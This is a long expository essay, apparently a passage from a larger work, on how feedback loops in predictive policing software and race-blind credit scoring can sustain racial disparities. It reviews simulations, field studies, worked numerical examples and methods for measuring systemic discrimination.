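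### Dropping some of the records

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the software's inputs rather than changing the software. The police force drops each discovered incident from the data with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. Suppose districts A and B both have a crime rate of 10 percent, but A receives 90 of every 100 patrols. Officers will discover about nine crimes in A and one in B. The force then drops nine-tenths of the records from A and one-tenth from B, which leaves 0.9 from each on average. The filtered data show the districts as equal, and the next patrols can move towards an even split.

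The filter also works for unequal rates. If A gets a share x of the patrols, its filtered records are proportional to x × 0.10 × (1 − x), and B's to (1 − x) × 0.11 × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so the records accumulate in the ratio 10 to 11 however the patrols are currently divided. Reported incidents don't need the filter because, in the model, patrols do not affect whether a resident calls. In the Oakland simulations, the repaired urn approached the correct shares, and the repaired PredPol forecasts fluctuated around them with a lot of noise.

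Some of that noise comes from throwing data away. In the example with a 90–10 split, the force discards its records of 82 percent of the crimes its officers discover. A force could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

The repair is hard to apply because a force has to know which incidents its officers discovered and how often they visited each place. The Markup (2021), an American investigative news site, asked dozens of agencies that had used PredPol for data on officers' visits, and nearly all refused. The police in Portage, Michigan, supplied data for two days out of nearly three years. The repair also assumes that residents report crime evenly, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it might fail if reporting is uneven.

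### Trials with burglary and car theft

PredPol's founders object that the Oakland simulation used the wrong crimes. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) points out that most place-based systems forecast crimes that the public reports. Any feedback loop in those systems would therefore direct police towards places where residents call them. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol, which is a reason to check their evidence with care, but the objection is sound and the urn model supports it.

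Brantingham and colleagues used data from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, which Mohler and colleagues first reported in 2015. Every day officers received a map of 20 squares to patrol when they had time. Whether an algorithm or a human crime analyst chose the squares was random, and the officers did not know which had. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps. Brantingham and colleagues write at the start of their paper that the algorithm doubled the amount of crime prevented, but later concede that the estimates are too imprecise to show that it did better than the analysts.

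The proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the comparison days. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly. Inside the chosen squares, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime also happened there. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third.

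So the algorithm did not make arrests more racially unequal than the analysts' maps did. But Brantingham and colleagues say that the study cannot show whether the arrests on either kind of day were biased. The study is also a weak test for a loop, because the maps alternated from day to day. In the simulations, the problem comes entirely from a loop's slow build-up. That build-up takes months and would affect both kinds of day, since the analysts and the algorithm both relied on police data.

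### What patrols do to the records

Jabri comes closer to measuring the missing link. In November 2019, the jurisdiction she studied, which has more than a million residents, added home and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its daytime maps. The software kept calculating the old map in the background, but officers no longer saw it. Jabri could therefore compare the squares officers were told to patrol with squares that the old map selected but officers were not told to patrol.

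Serious property and violent crimes fell by about three for every thousand times a square appeared on the officers' maps, a drop of nearly 30 percent, and crime did not move to neighbouring squares. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per thousand, an increase roughly equal to the average rate for such squares. Officers nearby may have heard more shots, or residents may have been more willing to call when they could see police. There was weaker evidence of a rise in traffic incidents, which are seldom recorded unless an officer makes a stop.

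Patrols can therefore either raise or lower the number of recorded incidents. Gunshot calls were one of PredPol's inputs in this jurisdiction, so the extra calls would have raised a square's later forecasts and reinforced the loop. Most of the serious crimes were also inputs, and they fell by about six times as much as the calls rose. If the software counted all of these incidents equally, patrolling a square lowered its later forecasts overall and sent officers elsewhere. This is a balancing loop, the opposite of the reinforcing loop in the Oakland simulation. A force that fed traffic stops or drug offences into the same software would probably get a reinforcing loop. Jabri likewise concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

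Racial gaps in arrests still widened. In and around the patrolled squares, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionally. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents seem to have risen, though that evidence is weaker. The forecasts did not use traffic incidents, so the gap in traffic arrests did not feed back into them and is a one-way effect of sending officers to particular places. Jabri's 2023 draft suggests that racially unequal enforcement gets worse when a square is on the map. Jabri had no data on where officers went, and the results come from one jurisdiction.

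### Victims who do not call the police

PredPol's defence depends on reported crime being a fair guide to where crime happens. Akpinar and colleagues tested that assumption by simulating crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using survey data on how often people in each district are victims of crime and how often victims tell the police. Districts where few victims go to the police got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had, according to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026). The cause was the data rather than the formula, since an aftershock model like PredPol's and a simple moving average both produced this result.

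The harm here is too little protection, whereas in Oakland it was too much policing. Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate patrols, so their result runs in only one direction, from low reporting to neglect. Neglected residents could plausibly lose faith in the police and report even less, which would create a loop, but the simulation did not test this. Ensign and colleagues' repair would not help with or without a loop, because it does not adjust reported incidents.

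An officer's judgement also affects some reported incidents, because someone has to decide how serious a complaint is. In another simulation that Semsar and colleagues summarize, Brantingham changed the records as biased officers might. Adding 10 percent more crimes noticeably shifted PredPol's estimates, but removing crimes did so only when the share removed was fairly large.

### Whether the software is to blame

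A police force without prediction software usually has a map of recent crime, which relies on the same records. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps in a simulation of 300 days in Baltimore. They treated the city's real crime records as the true pattern of crime and gave each officer in a neighbourhood a 50 percent chance of detecting a given crime. Across eight settings, they varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported anything. One version of the hot-spot map used a month of data, and the other used a year or more.

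PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and it divided officers most equally between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. However, its patrols matched crime less evenly across neighbourhoods over time in all eight. The same happened in six settings with the one-month map and in three with the longer map. Traditional hot-spot policing can produce the same loop, and PredPol's main disadvantage was that its bias grew faster.

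Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used records of aggravated assault, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all recorded crimes. This fits the urn model, where patrols follow whatever yields the most records, and it counts against the common assumption that these feedback loops always work against Black residents. However, the simulation assumes that police records contain all crime, that residents report it at the same rate everywhere, and that patrols deter none of it. Jabri's results make the last assumption doubtful.

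Semsar and colleagues also discuss a simulation by Chapman and colleagues that scattered crimes at random over a map and sent police to the ten highest-ranked areas. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, although no area was more prone to crime than another. Semsar and colleagues object that this may only reflect the shortage of officers, since ten areas would have received officers anyway. But when Chapman and colleagues stopped the patrols' discoveries from affecting later forecasts, no hot spots appeared, so the feedback contributed.

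### Millions of real predictions

The Markup's investigation is the main evidence on PredPol's recommendations to police forces. Reporters found the company's files unprotected on the internet and analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In 84 percent of these places, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. Most white residents lived in neighbourhoods with fewer predictions than the median, or none, in 20 of the 38 places, while most Black residents did in only four. In every department that supplied arrest figures, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions already had higher arrest rates.

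PredPol's chief executive said that residents reported more crime in the areas with more predictions. The data cannot show whether this is true, because they contain forecasts but no independent measure of crime. A racial gap in forecasts might come from biased records, real differences in crime, or differences in how often people call the police.

The predictions covered many kinds of crime. Some departments asked for forecasts of assaults and vehicle break-ins. Piscataway, New Jersey, got nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences, and Black residents there were arrested for cannabis possession at twice the rate of white residents. The company says its software should not be used for offences that leave so much to an officer's discretion, but it lets each force decide. The Oakland scenario was therefore not just hypothetical, though most forces did not use the product that way. Piscataway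 was one of ten places that did not follow the general racial pattern, partly because many of its predictions concerned drink-driving and traffic on main roads.

The link from forecasts to patrols looks weak. In Plainfield, New Jersey, police records showed officers responding to less than 2 percent of predictions, although the records may be incomplete. The inspector general in Los Angeles found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. In arrest data from eleven departments, arrests in predicted areas were about as frequent on days with a prediction as on days without one. The Markup counted 3,276 predictions of assault at one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, where police made 31 arrests over the same period, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said that the department had set up too many shifts and so received duplicate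 predictions. Forecasts cannot create a feedback loop if officers ignore them, but the force may still have one if officers go to the usual neighbourhoods out of habit.

### Where forces still use it

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after the inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where the company was founded, banned predictive policing the same year. According to a 2026 review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, predictive policing has largely receded as a separate product. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's clients and now sells forecasts as part of a wider set of police software.

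Doubts about usefulness seem to have contributed as much as doubts about fairness. A randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime from a model the local police had built, according to the R Street Institute. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield found that they almost never matched a reported crime. A 2024 systematic review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strongest standard of evidence.

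The institute is more hopeful about risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. More arrests in an area do not give it more bus stops, so this method should weaken the loop. Some of the loop remains because analysts generally use recorded crime to identify the risky features.

British forces have also used these methods. Kent Police took part in the early PredPol trials, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police among systems in use. It warns that arrests are a poor measure of offending and can send officers back to the same hot spots. Some agencies now select people as well as places. Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage describes U.S. Border Patrol units that use financial data to choose which drivers to stop.

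## Testing for a loop in lending

A bank's records depend on its own earlier decisions, much as a police force's do, so lending could form a feedback loop too. But American lenders and federal agencies once used race openly, so part of today's racial gap in lending may be left over from rules that no longer exist.

### Redlining and federal mortgage insurance

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that refinanced mortgages, mapped more than 200 cities in the 1930s and graded each neighbourhood from A to D as a lending risk. It coloured D areas red, which gave redlining its name. Its assessors treated the presence of Black residents as a reason for a low grade. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) began insuring private lenders against default in 1934. It too told its valuers to mark down racially mixed areas, and it recommended deed clauses that barred Black buyers,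 so none of these rules was locally neutral.

Economists disagree about how much damage the maps did. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (2021), Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder compared areas on either side of the boundaries between grades. Many of these areas had differed before HOLC drew the maps, so the researchers looked for boundaries where the earlier differences were small. They also compared cities with populations just above and just below HOLC's cutoff for making maps. They concluded that, for decades, the maps reduced home ownership, house values and rents, and increased segregation.

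*New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2021), by Fishback and colleagues, disputes the role of the maps. It found that HOLC lent widely to Black homeowners, while the FHA avoided the poor urban neighbourhoods where most Black city residents lived. The FHA had done so from the start, using its own data, and its pattern of insurance hardly changed after HOLC drew its maps. In a related study, Fishback and other co-authors estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps explained at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in D areas. Most of these households already lived in distressed neighbourhoods because of earlier discrimination.

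Both sides accept that federal mortgage policy excluded Black neighbourhoods. They disagree about which agency's decisions mattered. A boundary comparison cannot fully settle that, because the FHA and private lenders may have avoided the same areas for their own reasons. Either way, the exclusion could have started a loop. Without mortgages, fewer people can buy houses in an area or pay for repairs. Prices then fall, and a lender who looks only at prices has a reason not to lend there. Congress banned racial discrimination in mortgage lending in 1968 and in other credit during the 1970s, but those laws did not restore the prices.

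### Possible loops in race-blind scoring

Lenders now rely heavily on credit scores, which credit bureaus calculate from a person's history of debts and payments. VantageScore 4.0, for example, runs from 300 to 850 and predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years. The bureaus are not allowed to use race, income, address or age. A lender has an obvious reason to care about repayment, so a cut-off based on the score is a locally neutral rule.

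Such a rule could still form a loop. A missed payment lowers the score, the lower score raises the interest rate on the next loan, and the higher rate makes another missed payment likelier. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rate on a new car loan was 6.87 percent for borrowers with "prime" scores and 9.83 percent for those one category lower. On a five-year loan of $20,000, that difference adds $28 a month, or $1,708 in total. It also reports that rates on personal loans were about 14 percent for people with scores around 700 and about 30 percent for people below 629.

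To test for this loop, a researcher would need to compare similar borrowers who received different scores or interest rates by chance. Higher default rates among people with low scores are not enough evidence, because scores are designed to predict default. Bakker and colleagues leave the effect of the score on repayment to future work, so their study can neither confirm nor rule out this loop.

Another loop could arise because a lender sees repayments only from the people it approved. If its software wrongly rates some kind of applicant as risky, the lender rejects them and never sees the repayments that would correct the mistake. Credit bureaus weaken this loop by pooling records from many lenders. Student loans also weaken it, because the federal government offers most of them on the same terms regardless of credit score, so they supply information about people whom other lenders would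 have rejected. They play a similar role to residents' crime reports in the urn model. Of the Black adults who had any credit account by age 20 in 2020, 56 percent had started with a student loan, compared with 33 percent of white adults.

Rejections might also discourage people from applying, as in the sampling loop that Pagan and colleagues describe. There is little sign of that among young adults. Credit inquiries mostly come from applications, and at age 25 the average Black adult had 2.2 on file, compared with 1.7 for the average white adult.

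Thin files, which contain few accounts or a short history, could sustain a loop of their own. Suppose half of a group of new borrowers each have a 95 percent chance of repaying, the other half have a 65 percent chance, and a lender requires 85 percent. With long files, the lender could tell the two halves apart. With thin files, everyone appears to have an 80 percent chance, so the lender rejects them all. The safer half then cannot open the accounts that would show how reliable they are. If the lender required only 75 percent, it would approve everyone, so thin files do the most harm to groups whose average chance of repaying is below the cut-off.

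Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) found that scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain limited information rather than because the formula excludes race. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups removed about half of the gap in approval rates. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the files may contain little information because missed payments early in adulthood make it harder to get more credit. Few people lack a score altogether; at age 35, 93 percent of Black adults and 96 percent of white adults have one.

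### Calibration and balance

Bakker and colleagues linked credit bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020 the mean credit score was 719 for white adults and 621 for Black adults. The researchers tested the scores for bias using two definitions of bias and got opposite results.

A credit score is calibrated if borrowers with the same score fall behind on their debts at the same rate, whatever their group. These scores are not calibrated across Black and white borrowers. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 47 percent of white borrowers and 61 percent of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. Unequal scores cannot explain this difference, because these borrowers all had the same score. The score therefore underestimates the difference in risk between the two groups. If the formula could use race, the gap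 in average scores would grow from about 100 points to about 130.

A credit score is balanced if people who later repay equally well had the same scores on average, whatever their group. Among people who did not fall 90 days behind in the next four years, Black borrowers' scores had been 71 points lower than white borrowers'. Even among people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, the gap was about 13 points. The Black and white borrowers in this last group must have differed in other factors used to calculate the score, such as how much of their credit limit they used or how old their accounts were.

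Black borrowers who repay have usually had lower scores than white borrowers who repay. A lender who treats a score of 650 as the same risk for everyone will also see more defaults among Black borrowers. Blattner and Nelson found no calibration bias among borrowers who only just qualified for a home loan. Mortgage lenders check more than the score, which might explain the different result.

An example shows why fixing one problem makes the other worse. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 90 percent of those with a high score repay and 40 percent of those with a low score repay, so the score is calibrated.

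| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 800 people, of whom 720 repay | 400 people, of whom 360 repay |
| Low score | 200 people, of whom 80 repay | 600 people, of whom 240 repay |
| Share of repayers who had a high score | 90% | 60% |

To give 90 percent of group B's repayers a high score, the bureau would have to move up another 180 of them. It cannot tell them apart from the other low scorers, so it would have to move up 450 people, 270 of whom will default. Only 64 percent of group B's high scorers would then repay, compared with 90 percent of group A's.

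The general proof is short. Express the score as a predicted chance of repaying, and let p be the share of a group that repays. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must also be p. Suppose the score is balanced too, so that people who repay have an average score of a and people who default have an average score of b, whatever their group. Then:

p = pa + (1 − p)b

p(1 − a + b) = b

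Since a and b are the same for every group, p must be the same as well. The only exception is a perfect score, with a = 1 and b = 0, because the equation then holds for any p. So when groups repay at different rates, no imperfect score can be both calibrated and balanced. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published a result of this kind in 2016.

Neither kind of bias is evidence of a loop, because both would appear whatever caused the difference in repayment. A loop could even make a score look more accurate than it is. If low scores lead to high interest rates and the high rates cause defaults, the defaults seem to confirm the scores.

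### When the gaps appear

The gaps are already large in early adulthood. By age 25, 69 percent of Black adults and 31 percent of white adults have a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report. If a loop kept enlarging the gap throughout adulthood, older people should have a wider one, but the gap in average scores is 97 points at age 30 and 92 points at age 60. These figures compare people of different ages in 2020 rather than following the same people over time, though data from earlier years show broadly the same pattern.

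A loop could still be maintaining the gap. Bakker and colleagues divided people into fifths by their 2008 credit scores. The second and fourth fifths were 134 points apart that year and 122 points apart in 2020. Late payments drop off a credit report after about seven years, so the old ones alone cannot explain why the gap lasted. New late payments may have replaced them, either because of a loop or because people's circumstances had not changed.

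The kinds of debt involved are evidence against unequal credit terms as the main early cause. At age 25, 37 percent of Black adults had a non-medical bill in collections, compared with 11 percent of white adults. The figures were 24 and 10 percent for medical bills, and 13 and 5 percent for student loans at least 90 days late. Phone companies, for example, generally charge everyone the same prices, and the government sets the terms of most student loans. There is evidence of discrimination in car loans and mortgages, but few 25-year-olds have either.

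This argument is good on how the gap begins but weaker on what happens later. Someone with an expensive car loan might pay it first and miss a phone bill, so the terms of one debt can cause a default on another. Even if credit terms do not start the gap, they could help maintain it from age 30 onwards, when more people have mortgages and car loans.

Controlling for more than a decade of past and future income removes about 30 percent of the racial gap in repayment, and also controlling for wealth barely changes what remains. Bakker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which families who received $1,000 a month for three years did not become significantly less likely to fall behind on their debts.

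The strongest causal evidence concerns the counties where people grew up. Bakker and colleagues compared children who made the same move between counties at different ages. Each year of childhood in a county whose repayment rate was 1 percentage point higher raised the child's own later repayment rate by about 0.02 points. Ten years in a county with a rate 10 points higher would therefore add about 2 points. The method assumes that families who move to such counties when their children are young do not differ from those who move later in other ways that matter. In support of this, the researchers found that the timing of a move made no difference among moves before the child's birth or among moves after about age 23.

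That result explains most of the variation between hometowns. The evidence on race is less direct. When children move to a new county, their repayment moves towards that of their own racial group there. Bakker and colleagues take this to suggest that the racial gap would largely disappear if Black and white children grew up in counties without one. They think social networks matter most, because people can turn to them for money in an emergency and learn from them how credit works.

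Causes in childhood could still be part of a loop that takes a generation to complete. Parents' credit scores strongly predict whether their children repay, even after controls for the income and wealth of both. If being refused credit harms parents' finances, and that harm affects how their children later manage debt, lending decisions today could widen the gap among borrowers 20 years from now. The study does not test this. It also does not test the legacy of redlining, because it compares whole counties, and most redlining divided neighbourhoods within them.

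In survey data, the racial gap in repayment almost disappears among people who make similar use of payday loans and other expensive alternatives to bank credit. This finding could support either view. People may use these lenders because their families always have, or because banks rejected them. If banks rejected them, the payday loan is a step in the loop, and controlling for it hides the effect of the rejection.

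### How a loan can lower the borrower's score

If refusals harm people, lending to more of them seems the natural remedy. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show that it can backfire. They assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

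This is zero when ρ is two-thirds. Someone with an 80 percent chance of repaying can expect to gain 30 points, and someone with a 50 percent chance can expect to lose 37.5.

If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80 percent chance of repaying. It therefore rejects people with a 67 to 80 percent chance, although they would gain on average from a loan. A quota that makes the bank lend to these people helps the group, but one that also makes it lend to people well below 67 percent harms the group.

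Suppose 100 people from a disadvantaged group apply to a bank for loans. Twenty have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have a 75 percent chance and 60 have a 40 percent chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Loans made | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20 (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40 | +14.25 |
| 60 | +2.25 |
| 80 | −9.75 |

Liu and colleagues ran the calculation with the 2003 credit scores of about 300,000 Americans. One rule required the bank to lend to the same proportion of Black and white applicants. This rule lowered the average Black score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one, because the bank then lent to so few people of either race that the common rate stayed below the harmful level. Another rule, which equalized approval rates between Black and white applicants who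 would repay, did not lower the average Black score in either case.

Equal lending rates put small groups at greater risk, because the bank makes most of its profit from the larger group and so sets the common rate close to what suits that group. The risk is lower if the bank has been underestimating the smaller group's ability to repay, because some of the extra loans then go to people who should already have had them. The calibration results give little reason to expect such underestimation on average, since Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers with the same score.

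The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and the model covers a single round of lending. It also assumes that a refusal does not lower the applicant's score. If a refusal pushes someone towards a payday lender, a risky bank loan may still be the better option.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the model to the bank's later losses. A loan at the bank's break-even score loses nothing on average. A borrower who repays comes back with a higher score and is more profitable, and the bank can refuse one who defaults. Lending slightly below break-even can therefore pay off later. In one simulation, with the same score gain of 75 points for repayment and loss of 150 for default, lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 reduced the bank's losses in the next round and left the cut-off for white applicants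 unchanged. When the fairness rule also made the bank stricter with white applicants, the losses from that strictness outweighed the benefit.

They also found a case in which a bank's figures improve because its borrowers do worse. A bank might measure its success by how many applicants it judges correctly, where the mistakes are loans that default and refusals of people who would have repaid. If the bank lends to more risky borrowers and they default, their scores fall, and the bank will be right to refuse more of them next time. In a simulation where scores could only fall, the bank's accuracy improved while Black applicants became less likely to repay.

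### The subprime trap

In these models, the bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) instead considers a bank that is wrong about a whole group and never finds out. Earlier research found that Black and Hispanic borrowers, even those with good credit records, were more likely to end up with high-cost lenders. The model is meant to explain how that disparity could last.

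A mainstream bank and a subprime lender, which charges more, serve two groups that are equally profitable on average. Each lender must keep the chance of a large loss below a fixed limit, as banking rules often require. Suppose the mainstream bank expects to earn $5 million from lending to the minority group and may accept at most a 5 percent chance of losing more than $10 million. If its profits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $8 million, the chance of such a loss is 3 percent and the bank can lend. If it wrongly believes that the standard deviation is $12 million, it calculates a chance of 11 percent and does not lend.

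Because the mainstream bank makes no loans to the minority group, it sees no repayments and its estimate never changes. The subprime lender's higher rates protect it against losses, so it lends to the group and learns how the group actually repays, but the mainstream bank does not see those results. The group therefore pays higher rates indefinitely. A temporary subsidy or guarantee ends this cycle. In the example, about $4.7 million would be enough to bring the bank within its limit. The bank then lends, observes the repayments and corrects its estimate. After that it no longer needs the subsidy, and competition pushes down the subprime lender's rates.

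The paper is purely theoretical. It assumes that lenders do not share information, which may make the trap look more likely than it is, because real lenders can see many repayments to other lenders in a credit report. It also assumes that the bank gives its original belief no more weight than a single observed result, so a few repayments can change that belief. This may make the trap look easier to escape than it is, because a bank with a firmer belief would need the subsidy for longer.

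The bank's rule is also not locally neutral, because it depends on the applicant's group. But a race-blind rule could create a similar trap, with a racial gap, if the bank held the same mistaken belief about everyone with a thin credit file and Black applicants were more likely to have thin files.

### Investing according to expected treatment

A race-blind rule can form a loop even if the decision-maker has no mistaken beliefs. In Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, people decide whether to become qualified, for instance by training for a job, and an institution uses one rule to judge everyone. People invest if:

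reward × (chance of acceptance if qualified − chance of acceptance if unqualified) > cost

The rule matters because the signs of being qualified can differ between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, acceptance is worth $8,000, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 in each group. A rule designed for group A makes no mistakes about A but misjudges 20 percent of B's qualified members and 20 percent of its unqualified members. Qualifying is worth the full $8,000 to members of A, but only $4,800 to members of B, because it raises their chance of acceptance from 20 to 80 percent. If people invest in qualifying when it is worth more than it costs, 80 percent of A and 48 percent of B will invest.

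If the institution gains more from a qualified applicant than it loses on an unqualified one, it chooses the rule that suits the group with more qualified people, even if the difference is small. If 51 percent of A and 49 percent of B start out qualified, the institution adopts A's rule, and the gap grows from 2 points to 32 in a single round. The gap then stays at 32 points because the institution has even more reason to keep that rule. A compromise rule would lead 64 percent of each group to invest, but the institution would abandon it at the slightest difference between the groups.

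This resembles Loury's college admissions example, in which officers' low expectations of a group discouraged its members from preparing. Here, though, the institution is right about how many people in each group are qualified, and it applies the rule without considering anyone's race.

The result does not carry over easily to lending, where a default usually costs much more than a repaid loan earns. The institution in the model then mainly tries to avoid unqualified applicants, so it chooses the rule that suits the group with more of them. That group invests more and the other invests less, and in the next round the institution switches to the rule that suits the other group. The advantage therefore alternates between the groups. The model also assumes that people know how lenders treat their group and decide accordingly. But many of the first missed payments in the credit data are on phone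 and medical bills, and people probably miss those for reasons other than expecting a bank to reject them.

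## Measuring what one institution passes on to another

A race-blind credit score can carry a large racial gap into every decision that uses it. To measure how much of a gap one institution passes to the next, a researcher has to separate any gap the decision-maker adds from the one that already existed among applicants.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a method. They compare equally qualified people from two groups, and call the average difference in how a decision-maker treats them total discrimination. It has two parts:

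total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

The direct part is different treatment of otherwise identical applications. The systemic part comes through other traits that earlier decisions have shaped, such as a criminal record or work experience.

The employer in the opening example rejects everyone with a criminal record, so the direct part is zero. Black and white applicants offend at the same rate, but 4.5 percent of Black applicants have a record, compared with 3 percent of white applicants. If "equally qualified" means equally likely to have offended, total discrimination is 1.5 percentage points, all of it systemic. If it means having the same record, total discrimination is zero.

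### Who counts as equally qualified

Bohren and colleagues use an invented example about cancer screening to show how much this choice matters. A nurse asks each patient about family history and writes up the answers. A doctor then reads the file, talks to the patient and decides whether to recommend a test. Three economists look for racial discrimination, and each holds something different constant.

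| What the economist holds equal | Who gets more recommendations |
|---|---|
| The nurse's file and what the patient tells the doctor | Black patients, by a little |
| What the patient tells the nurse and the doctor | White patients, by a little |
| Whether the patient has cancer | White patients, by a lot |

All three results are correct. Nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language, and the doctor partly corrects for this by favouring Black patients over white patients with the same file. Black patients are also less likely to know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer, because their families saw doctors less often. Only the last comparison detects this difference. The two problems also need different remedies, since better note-taking would not supply a family history that the patient never knew.

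Studies of mortgage lending often make the narrowest comparison, between applicants with similar credit scores and debts. Pager and Shepherd questioned this practice. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes research that found far less racial discrimination in mortgage decisions in 2018 and 2019 than in 1990. The studies of both periods compared applicants this way.

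The widest choice is to treat everybody as equally qualified. Total discrimination then equals the entire racial gap, whatever caused it, and the measure has the circularity that Jussim complained of. Bohren and colleagues want researchers to state which earlier decisions they are including, and don't recommend one choice for every purpose. They admit that people disagree about some cases, such as whether to include a woman's decision not to ask for a raise if it results from how she was brought up.

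One choice between these extremes is to compare people who would do the job equally well, which comes close to the legal idea of disparate impact. In *Griggs*, the diploma rule had no direct part, and the systemic part came from the difference in diplomas between Black and white workers who could do the same job. For a credit score, the equivalent is to compare people who later repay equally well, which is the test of balance.

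Bohren and colleagues describe systemic discrimination as the result of direct discrimination in other decisions, but their calculation only measures whether equally qualified people arrive with different traits. In the invented city, police send patrols to districts without considering race, and the 1.5-point gap still counts as systemic. So a large systemic part does not prove that some earlier official treated people differently because of race.

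The systemic part can also arise in several ways, which call for different remedies:

- **Biased information.** Black defendants may have longer records than white defendants who pose the same risk. A judge who knows this can read the records differently, though that is itself direct discrimination.
- **Imprecise information.** A lender can't correct for a thin credit file and needs better data.
- **Real differences in skill.** A worker who was refused training may now be less productive. Better information will not close this gap, because the employer is already right about the worker's productivity.

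### Three sets of résumés

An ordinary audit study sends employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counts the replies, so it measures only direct discrimination. Bohren and colleagues' iterated audit adds a step that measures how an earlier decision changed the application.

Bohren and colleagues tried this method on hiring managers in the December 2023 version of *Systemic Discrimination*. Devah Pager's audit, published in 2003, had found that Black applicants for entry-level jobs got less far in the hiring process than equally qualified white applicants. Bohren and colleagues used this difference to generate realistic work histories for the two groups. They then made three sets of résumés that were otherwise similar.

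| Set | Names | Work experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | Distinctively white | What white applicants would have gained |
| B | Distinctively Black | What white applicants would have gained |
| C | Distinctively Black | What Black applicants would have gained |

The gap between A and B is direct discrimination, the gap between B and C is systemic discrimination, and the gap between A and C is the total. Managers rated, on a scale of 1 to 10, how likely they were to hire each applicant. The total gap was about 20 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. The direct part was small and statistically insignificant, so almost all of the gap was systemic. An ordinary audit, which compares only A and B, would have found almost no gap.

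The managers knew about Pager's results and how the differences in experience had arisen, but still rated set C lower. That need not be a mistake, because someone with more experience may do the job better, even if the experience was handed out unfairly.

A laboratory experiment in the same paper removed that justification. Participants predicted how many tasks a worker had completed and earned more for accurate predictions. Workers were randomly assigned to two groups, and the performance signal was too high for one group and too low for the other. The first set of participants knew about the bias but corrected for only some of it. A second set saw the first set's assessments and made no significant correction, apparently assuming that the first set had already corrected for the bias. Telling decision-makers that the incoming data are biased may therefore do little good.

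In another experiment, two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of their effort, and one company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Members of that group responded by working less. They then earned less from the other company too, although it treated everyone alike. The harm passed from one company to the other even though they shared no records, much as it did in Loury's example of college admissions.

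### From a first job to the next

The journal version of the paper relies on two field experiments. Bohren and colleagues' October 2024 draft gives detailed figures for both. In one experiment, the researchers sent fictitious applications to car businesses across the United States. Some applicants had no work experience and others had held one similar job. The table shows how often employers called them back.

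| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Employers discriminated most against beginners. Since experience also raised the chance of a callback, a Black applicant who missed out on a first job was at a disadvantage when applying for the next one, even with an employer who ignored race.

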